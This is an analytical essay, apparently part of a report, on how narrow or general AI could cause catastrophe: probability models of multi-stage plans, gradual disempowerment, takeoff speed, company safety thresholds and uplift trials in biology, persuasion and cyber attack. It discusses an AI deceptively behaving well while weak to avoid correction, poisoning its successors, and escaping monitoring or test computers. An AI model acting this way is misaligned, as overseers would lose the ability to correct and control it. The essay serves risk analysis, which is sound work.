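A simple calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. The plan is invented, and so are its probabilities. Suppose it has six stages, and an AI system has a 0.95 chance of succeeding at each of the two that suit it and a 0.3 chance at each of the other four. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.95² × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.0073,

or about 0.7 per cent. Making the system perfect at its two best stages would raise this only to 0.8 per cent. A mediocre generalist with a 0.6 chance at every stage would succeed 4.7 per cent of the time, more than six times as often as the specialist. This is the weakest-stage argument in numbers.

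Now suppose that people take over some of the weak stages, and have a 0.95 chance of succeeding at each one.

| Weak stages taken over by people | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 74% |

In the last row, a narrow system plus competent helpers does as well as an AI system with a 0.95 chance at all six stages. Without the AI, the same people would have only a 0.05 chance at each of the two stages where it excels, and would succeed about 0.2 per cent of the time. Narrow AI is therefore most dangerous when the people using it already have nearly everything else they need.

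The helpers in the table are probably more capable than real ones would be. If they had a 0.6 chance of success at each of the four stages, the plan would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Willing helpers would also be much easier to find for some plans than for others. A few people want to commit mass murder, and many would help their own government to dominate its rivals, but hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, including their own family. A system whose plan led to extinction would usually have to deceive its helpers, and a narrow system is likely to lack that ability.

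Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose all four weak stages succeed when the authorities are distracted, which happens 30 per cent of the time, and fail otherwise. Each stage still has a 0.3 chance of success, but the plan now succeeds about 27 per cent of the time instead of 0.7 per cent. Alternatively, each stage might alert the authorities and make the next one harder. If the chances at the four weak stages are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the plan succeeds less than once in 3,000 attempts.

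The calculation also allows only one attempt at each stage. Ten independent tries would raise a 30 per cent chance of success at a stage to 97 per cent, and ten tries at each weak stage would raise the chance for the whole plan to about 80 per cent. An attacker can often rehearse computer work in private, but can't rehearse a confrontation with an army. Similarly, if 100 separate groups each tried the original plan once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 52 per cent, provided that the early failures did not lead governments to stop the later attempts.

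Sienicki and Sienicki have a more basic objection to multiplying factors together. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so the calculation treats every factor as essential. But a single act can have lasting effects even if the system that caused it stops immediately, and some failures require no clever strategy. A plan that uses a contagious disease may need several fewer stages. Removing two of the weak stages raises the 0.7 per cent to 8 per cent.

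The calculation also understates the general planner's chance of success, because it treats the six stages as fixed. A good planner would reject a plan with four weak stages and look for a better one. Being able to change plans is a large part of what makes general ability dangerous, and probabilities for a single plan cannot account for it.

### Ability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the debate should focus on an AI system's power to change the world rather than its level of intelligence. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago because they have better technology, even though their brains are much the same. By the same reasoning, a brilliant AI system with no money, equipment or permission to act could do very little. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting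 the power that AI systems get, partly with ordinary security methods such as monitoring and giving each system only the access its job requires.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that a system of modest ability can have large effects if it has a critical job or very many users, and that written limits on what a system may do are useless unless something enforces them. A program that can only produce text may also be influential if people act on what it writes. In the six-stage plan, getting access to a laboratory or a bank account could be a stage in itself, and a superhuman system might be no more likely than anyone else to succeed at it.

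One reply is that an AI can use its ability to get power. Swoboda and colleagues describe a superintelligence that starts with few resources and gains more by trading, persuading and hacking. Owners may also hand over power voluntarily. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies that let AI make decisions to outcompete those that refuse, and armies to face similar pressure. The security methods for limiting AI's power may then be much harder to apply than they sound, because every limit puts whoever imposes it at a disadvantage.

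Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a company would give a system important powers only after it had proved reliable in less important work. This is convincing for systems that fail through incompetence, because their mistakes would show up early, but less convincing for systems that can deceive. Bostrom warned that a misaligned system might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected, and behave badly only once its developers could no longer stop it. To do that, a system would have to understand its own situation and plan far ahead. A program that only designs viruses could do neither, so a good record in less important work is better evidence about narrow systems than about general ones.

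A malicious user is a different problem, because the user may already have the power to act on what an AI system produces. A government with laboratories and an army needs the system only for the ability it lacks. Limiting the system's own powers would achieve little if officials carried out what it designed.

### Losing influence without a takeover

A catastrophe may also happen without any plan that people could stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could permanently lose their influence through a long series of modest improvements in AI, without a superintelligence or any system that tries to seize power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do most of this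 work, people would lose much of their bargaining power even if they kept the right to vote.

Losses in one area could then speed up losses in another. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from companies that run on AI rather than from taxes on wages. It would have more reason to listen to those companies and less reason to educate its citizens. Less educated citizens would be less useful to employers, who would replace more of them with AI. Every decision could make sense to the people who made it, and each AI system could be doing what its owner wanted.

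In this account, AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough for employers to prefer it to people, even if it never outperforms the best people at anything. But it does have to be broad, because if many kinds of work still depended on people, those people could refuse to do it. Thousands of narrow systems, like the specialised services Drexler described, could together provide that breadth and take over most jobs. A rule that restricted only highly general systems might therefore not prevent this outcome.

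The main objection is that people could change course once they saw what was happening. They would still own companies and elect governments, and they could tax AI or reserve some jobs for humans. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that this would be enough, because people would have to act through institutions that were becoming less dependent on them, and countries that restricted AI might fall behind those that didn't. Past societies have taken power back from employers and rulers, but often by refusing to work or fight, and such refusals would achieve much less if machines could do both.

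It is also hard to say when a loss of influence becomes a catastrophe. Most people already have little say over the technology they depend on, and some might happily accept less influence for a long and comfortable life. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the answer depends partly on values, including which kinds of influence matter and whose. They do not count even very large-scale delegation as disempowerment if people can still reverse it.

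Whether people could reverse it is partly a practical question that institutions can test. For example, a hospital could run for a week without its AI systems and record which services failed and which skills its staff had lost. If the results got worse every year, its managers would still have the legal right to switch the systems off, but doing so would put more and more patients in danger.

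## How the speed of progress changes each kind of risk

People can protect themselves from a dangerous technology by building countermeasures, monitoring and correcting it, and stopping whoever controls it from becoming too powerful. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could weaken all three protections. Which one fails first depends on how fast AI progresses and which of its abilities improve.

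### Why a vaccine takes longer than a virus

Faster technological progress leaves people less time to respond to events, because it doesn't make them think faster or parliaments meet more often. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates this by compressing the past century into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped with the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

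Chan and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Defenders can make some preparations before they know what the virus is, such as stockpiling masks or keeping spare factories ready, but they have to do this before an outbreak starts.

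In cyber attacks, attackers and defenders are more evenly matched. An AI system that can find a flaw in a program can often help to fix it, so attack and defence could both move at machine speed. Chan and colleagues add that human organisations could still slow the defenders. A hospital may have to test a patch and wait for a quiet night to restart its machines, while an attacker needs nobody's approval. The hospital could let an AI system install every patch immediately, but it would give up some oversight.

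### How long people would be exposed

In a hypothetical case, AI's ability in a dangerous field doubles every four months, tests give the first warning two doublings before the ability becomes dangerous, and a countermeasure takes twelve months to design and deliver. The warning comes eight months ahead, so people are exposed for four months. If progress is ten times as fast, the warning comes 0.8 months (about 24 days) ahead, and people are exposed for 11.2 months.

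This assumes that faster AI doesn't help the defenders. Suppose instead that it also makes designing the countermeasure ten times faster, but doesn't speed up its delivery.

| Time to design | Time to deliver | Exposed period at the original pace | Exposed period at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 4 months | 11.2 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 4 months | 8.5 months |
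| 9 months | 3 months | 4 months | 3.1 months |
| 12 months | 0 months | 4 months | 0.4 months |

Vaccines are probably more like the second row and software patches more like the third, where faster progress shortens the exposed period. This happens whenever design originally takes longer than the eight months of warning, because speeding up both then saves more time on design than it removes from the warning. At very high speeds, design and warning both shrink to almost nothing, leaving an exposed period as long as delivery takes. Someone preparing for a fast takeoff should therefore care more about factories and slow approval procedures than about faster design.

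When progress is faster, the threat can advance further even though the exposed period is shorter. At the original pace, AI's ability doubles once between the start of the danger and the arrival of the countermeasure. In the third row at ten times the pace, it doubles nearly eight times. A patch that works against the first dangerous system may be useless by the time everyone has installed it.

Chan and colleagues also warn about the order in which abilities arrive. For example, models that could help someone make a biological weapon might come before adequate safeguards against misuse. Slower progress doesn't necessarily help with this. Suppose AI learns to design viruses six doublings before it learns to detect them reliably. The gap lasts two years if each doubling takes four months, but only 2.4 months if progress is ten times as fast. Slower progress therefore prolongs the danger when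 defenders are waiting for better AI, though it helps when they are waiting for people and factories.

### What fails first in each of four cases

If AI slowly becomes superhuman in a few fields, countermeasures will probably fail first, through neglect rather than lack of time. In the example, if each doubling took six months or more, the warning would come at least a year ahead, and people who started work at once would never be exposed. But they might delay, because it is hard to get money for protection against something that has never hurt anyone. Oversight should be less likely to fail, since people would still understand most of what a narrow system was doing.

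If narrow abilities improve fast, which safeguard fails first depends on the field. In biology, countermeasures fail first, because they can't be delivered fast enough. In cyber attack, checks on power between countries might fail first. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If both countries follow the same path and progress becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace.

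Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that such a lead could bring. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure might let a country dominate others without affecting nuclear deterrence. To gain a "strategic monopoly", the country would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding every submarine that carries them. That is much harder to do through hacking skill alone.

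If the fast-improving field is AI research itself, oversight is likely to fail first. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunities and expertise to find problems. A fast and general takeoff makes this worse, because people might have only weeks to examine each generation of models and would have to leave most of that work to other AI systems, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A misaligned system could also "poison" the development of its successors, so that a problem people missed in one generation would persist in later ones.

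Even if oversight held, a fast general takeoff could still destroy the checks on power by suddenly giving whoever controlled the system an enormous advantage. Fear of a rival gaining that advantage could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. They expect countries to deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". But this deterrence works only if rivals can detect and sabotage a project in time, which is harder in a faster takeoff.

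A slow and general takeoff leaves more time to build countermeasures and inspect new models. The checks on power probably weaken first, through people's gradual loss of influence, which Kulveit and his co-authors describe. Chan and colleagues add that if important government work were automated, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

AI could also go through several of these cases in turn. Chan and colleagues say that if it becomes superhuman at cyber attack and mathematics long before it is superhuman generally, society will have more time to respond. That time would help society prepare for general superintelligence, but not for cyber attack, which would already have arrived. Early skill at hacking could also weaken the protections against later risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, warns that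 a model able to get past monitoring or escape from an isolated test computer could undermine the company's ability to track all other risks.

### Whether a slower takeoff would be safer

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders try to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, which neither fully accepts. They argue that a slow takeoff gives society time to respond once the danger is clear, and that a continuous one avoids jumps past existing safeguards. Developers could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which should work best if the two are fairly similar.

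One argument is that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments tend to regulate in response to things that have already happened. It could therefore make sense to reach AGI sooner if that made takeoff longer. Reaching it sooner might do this by avoiding a "compute overhang". If developers stopped for several years while computing power kept growing, progress might jump when they started again.

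A reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, a company that hurries now gives up time before takeoff and may get nothing in return. The argument for hurrying also depends on whether overhangs are smaller now than they would be later, which the two writers list among the main points of disagreement.

A slow takeoff has drawbacks even if people can choose it. The two writers concede that more companies and countries would probably have powerful models. They think an early start would reduce this problem, because the few companies now in the lead could coordinate more easily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any group with a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. One group creates a risk of 1 per cent over one year, while twenty groups create a risk of about 63 per cent over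 five years. To get back to 1 per cent, defenders would have to use the extra time to cut each group's yearly risk about a hundredfold. However, the single group in a fast takeoff might do far more damage than any of the twenty, or end up ruling them.

A gradual rise can also be falsely reassuring. Every year that AI improves without causing a disaster, people who warn about it sound more alarmist, even if the next generation of systems will be able to do things that no earlier one could. There may never be an obvious moment to stop, and by the time most people are worried, hospitals and armies may depend on AI. Gradual progress does give engineers a better chance of catching a problem while they can still fix it, but only if somebody checks carefully at each step.

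A slow takeoff seems to help most with oversight and with countermeasures that need factories. It helps less with misuse by many different groups and does little to prevent the gradual loss of influence.

### Thresholds set field by field

The leading AI companies have written safety policies that depend on capability thresholds. Anthropic describes the principle of its policy as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. This works only if tests detect the ability early enough and the safeguards are ready before they are needed.

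OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without people |
| Cyber attack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
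| AI research | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI promised not to release a model that reached High without adequate safeguards. If a model reached Critical, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

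Only the thresholds for AI research concern the speed of takeoff. One of OpenAI's is met when a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and that pace lasts for several months. If "several months" means three, the company could produce three generations of models before it was sure it had reached the threshold. Testing for a superhuman research scientist should give an earlier warning, but that ability is harder to define.

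OpenAI tracks a field only if the harm would be immediate, or inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. Epidemics and cyber attacks fit this description much better than a slow loss of influence, which people might have years to remedy and still not do so. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it doesn't meet the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. Persuasion matters for checks on power because, as Chan and colleagues suggest, someone with private access to an advanced system could use it to influence important decision-makers.

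Even a threshold that looks precise can be hard to apply. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that an OpenAI model's attack on another company should count as Critical, and that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. About five weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model as Critical in cyber attack for the first time. In the fast version of the invented example, the warning period lasts 24 days, so a five-week argument would outlast it.

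By then OpenAI was already changing the framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to consider whether a rival had already released a similar model. In a slow takeoff with many companies at a similar stage, a rule like that could let the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

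In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two, the ability to fully automate entry-level research and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. In its more recent policy, the company asks whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress rather than by its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

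Judging by expected models makes sense if progress is fast, because it gives more warning than waiting for a test result. But outsiders will find it harder to check, and it is not clear how much the company must do once it has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports criticisms of the policy, including that the latest version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

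### Slowing the feedback directly

Developers could slow the takeoff instead of trying to build safeguards faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*).

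A waiting period sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the length of one round of feedback. Suppose each doubling in the fast version of the example requires a new generation of models, and the countermeasure still takes twelve months. A 14-day wait for each generation would shorten the exposed period from 11.2 months to about 10.3, and a 90-day wait would shorten it to about 5.3. These figures overstate the benefit, because older models could keep doing research during the wait.

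Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once full self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would total almost a year and a half. But a company that waited 90 days each time while its rivals did not could lose most of its lead, which is one reason to make the wait a legal requirement.

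### Limits on general ability

Unlike the company frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The ban applies to AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill proposed by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

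A ban on general superintelligence would not cover a system that surpassed people only at designing viruses. It might not cover automated AI research either, until the research was close to producing something superintelligent. In a fast takeoff, a project could then go from legal to illegal in only weeks, whereas a threshold for AI research would apply earlier. But in a slow takeoff, the ban could cover a system that thresholds for individual fields would miss because it is not alarming in any one field, even though it is good enough at everything to make people unnecessary.

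OpenAI has now proposed limits on general ability as well. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI wants shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

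According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A program that only designed viruses might predict ordinary text badly and still be dangerous, so OpenAI would need the other tests it wants to use alongside perplexity.

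OpenAI says that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI assistance, better AI would raise its own limit. Amodei's proposed law would combine both approaches. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that government agencies or licensed testers would examine models in biology, cyber attack, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would let a qualified agency set those thresholds.

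## Controlled experiments in biology, persuasion and cyber attack

Safety thresholds for a field are useful only if someone can measure how capable AI systems are in that field. Researchers have tried to do this with written tests, simulated computer networks and randomised trials. In a trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is the uplift from AI, which a test of the AI system alone can't measure.

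### Virology on paper

The best-known written test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. Its questions cover why laboratory experiments have gone wrong and how to fix them, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model in the original study answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions from their own areas of expertise.

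Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the number of experts at about three dozen. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on questions of this kind. If both figures describe the same people, about two of the experts did at least as well as o3, so "superhuman" was slightly too strong a word in 2025. The word fits better now that the latest models score 55 to 61 per cent, about level with teams of top virologists. That still falls short of Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence, which requires a machine to outperform a group the size of a whole research field.

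A published score may cover only part of the test. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that had no images, and warned that the results don't apply to the full test.

AI can also do a good deal of biology on a computer. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, leading models match or exceed human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled pieces of DNA. In a study of 57 novices, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet.

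### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

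The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. This setup is fairly realistic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. She also says those models are about as capable as the leading ones.

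Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, though it did not help them finish.

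Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

Even a modest gain could matter in a long plan. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of six independent stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all six by about 7.5. But gains don't always compound like this. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a multiplier of only about 1.3, and that estimate is just as uncertain.

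The trial was also too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they got, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

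So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence against a moderate one.

### How AI can pass the test without helping in the laboratory

A model that scores 43.8 per cent does about twice as well as the experts, but it still gets most of the questions wrong. A beginner is more likely than an expert to miss a bad answer and lose a week following it.

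A written question also makes the problem easier, because somebody who understands the experiment has already described it in the right technical terms. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and judge the reply. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28 per cent on the virology test, above the experts' average but well below what the leading model in the original study scored by itself. The novices therefore missed much of the help the models could have given.

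When the participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Hands-on skill was also a problem. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them without contaminating them. Biologists call this know-how tacit knowledge.

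How far the result applies to newer models depends on which of these obstacles mattered most. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors in the advice. They concluded that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also show that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a newer model choosing the right materials and method where an older one chose wrongly. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models might find a much larger uplift if bad advice was the main obstacle, or a similar one if it was missing hands-on skill.

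Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but far fewer participants than expected managed the other two core tasks.

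Nobody seems to have published results from a finished laboratory trial with 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies of uplift, including two laboratory studies that had only eight and ten participants and gave no clear evidence of an effect. Estimates from other studies have tended to rise with newer models. In 2024, a randomised exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift, while a later trial found uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. The studies used different tasks, so these results are only rough evidence of a trend.

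### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

Experiments on persuasion can come closer to the real activity, since people already try to change each other's minds in typed conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned them a human or an AI persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

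| Human persuaders | How many | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues also made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, and none exceeded the AI's average.

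AI therefore seems superhuman at short, typed arguments with strangers. The advantage appears to come mostly from speed. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence.

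The rules may have exaggerated the difference, because the human persuaders could not paste in text or start typing before the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. But an AI system's speed would matter even more outside the experiment, because it can keep up its pace in thousands of conversations at once.

At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Persuaders who made more claims changed more opinions. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up, so someone who wanted to use AI for propaganda would not need an accurate model.

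In the fourth experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After each conversation, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence. The donations were real money, but nobody could give more than £1.

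Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the fourth experiment a new bonus about four and a half months later, and found no remaining effect on donations.

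A lasting two-point shift could decide a close election if a campaign talked to nearly every voter for 15 minutes. Most voters would presumably refuse, whereas the people in the experiments were paid volunteers. But people who talk to AI every day might hear the same argument many times, and nobody knows whether the effects would build up.

It is less clear how well these results apply to an AI takeover. An AI system trying to gain power might have to persuade an engineer to break a security rule, or an officer to disobey an order. The engineer could lose their job, whereas someone who changes their mind about a policy risks nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, so an AI's advantage may not hold when it competes with friends and coworkers whom people already trust.

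### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A cyber attack can take place entirely on computers, so testers can let an AI system attempt one without human help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, an exercise from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The AI has to steal protected data from a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the testers score how many milestones the AI reaches and whether it gets the data. The paper's data come from five separate attempts, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

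Small differences in reliability at each step greatly change the chance of completing a long chain of steps. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of eventually getting past each of the 32 steps, and the steps are independent.

| Chance of getting past each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate at each step rose from 90 to 98 per cent would go from almost never completing the attack to completing it about half the time. Someone who counted only completed attacks might think that a dangerous ability had appeared suddenly, although the model's skill had improved gradually. The milestones show progress before any model completes the attack.

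Five attempts are also very few. A model with a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all five about one time in twenty, so a model that never succeeds in five attempts may still be quite capable. A model that gets stuck after a million tokens might also succeed if given fifty million. A result means little unless the testers report how many attempts they allowed and how much computing power each one used.

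A high score alone would not show that a model is superhuman at cyber attack. Skilled human attackers would also have to try the same network with the same tools. If they completed the attack more reliably than the model but took much longer, the model would be ahead only in speed. An estimate of how long an expert would need is helpful, but it is a weaker comparison than the one in the persuasion experiments, where human debaters did the task themselves.

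However, an AI system does not have to be superhuman to be dangerous in cyber attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack doesn't require a model to outperform people. Large numbers of copies can make up for ordinary ability, as Karnofsky argued about takeovers.

### From one ability to a whole attack

Models can do worse when a question is part of a larger job. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on choosing specialised biology software. Many scored around 80 per cent when the question stated what the software had to do, but all seven were less accurate when they had to work this out from a description of a research project. Refusals of the riskier questions explain only part of the drop, since models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

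Experiments also remove some of the obstacles an attacker would face. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. In the persuasion experiments, the other person had already agreed to talk. Tests on a simulated network don't show how a model would cope with security staff who notice an intruder and lock it out, unless the testers simulate that response too.

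Other conditions make the tests harder than real life. The laboratory novices could not ask a friend for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined group could hire someone with training and keep trying for years. So test results, whether good or poor, don't always show whether a real attack would succeed.

The largest gap is between testing separate abilities and testing a complete plan. Guerra says it is really hard to test the risk from end to end, so researchers have to rely on "snapshots" of particular stages. For example, testing each stage of the invented six-stage plan separately would not show whether its weak stages tend to succeed or fail together, and the plan's overall chance of success depends heavily on that.

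None of these experiments measures how likely a misaligned AI system is to attempt harm, either. The researchers told the AI to persuade people or break into the network, and the laboratory novices asked it for help. The results suggest what a malicious user could get from an AI system, or what a misaligned system could do if it tried.

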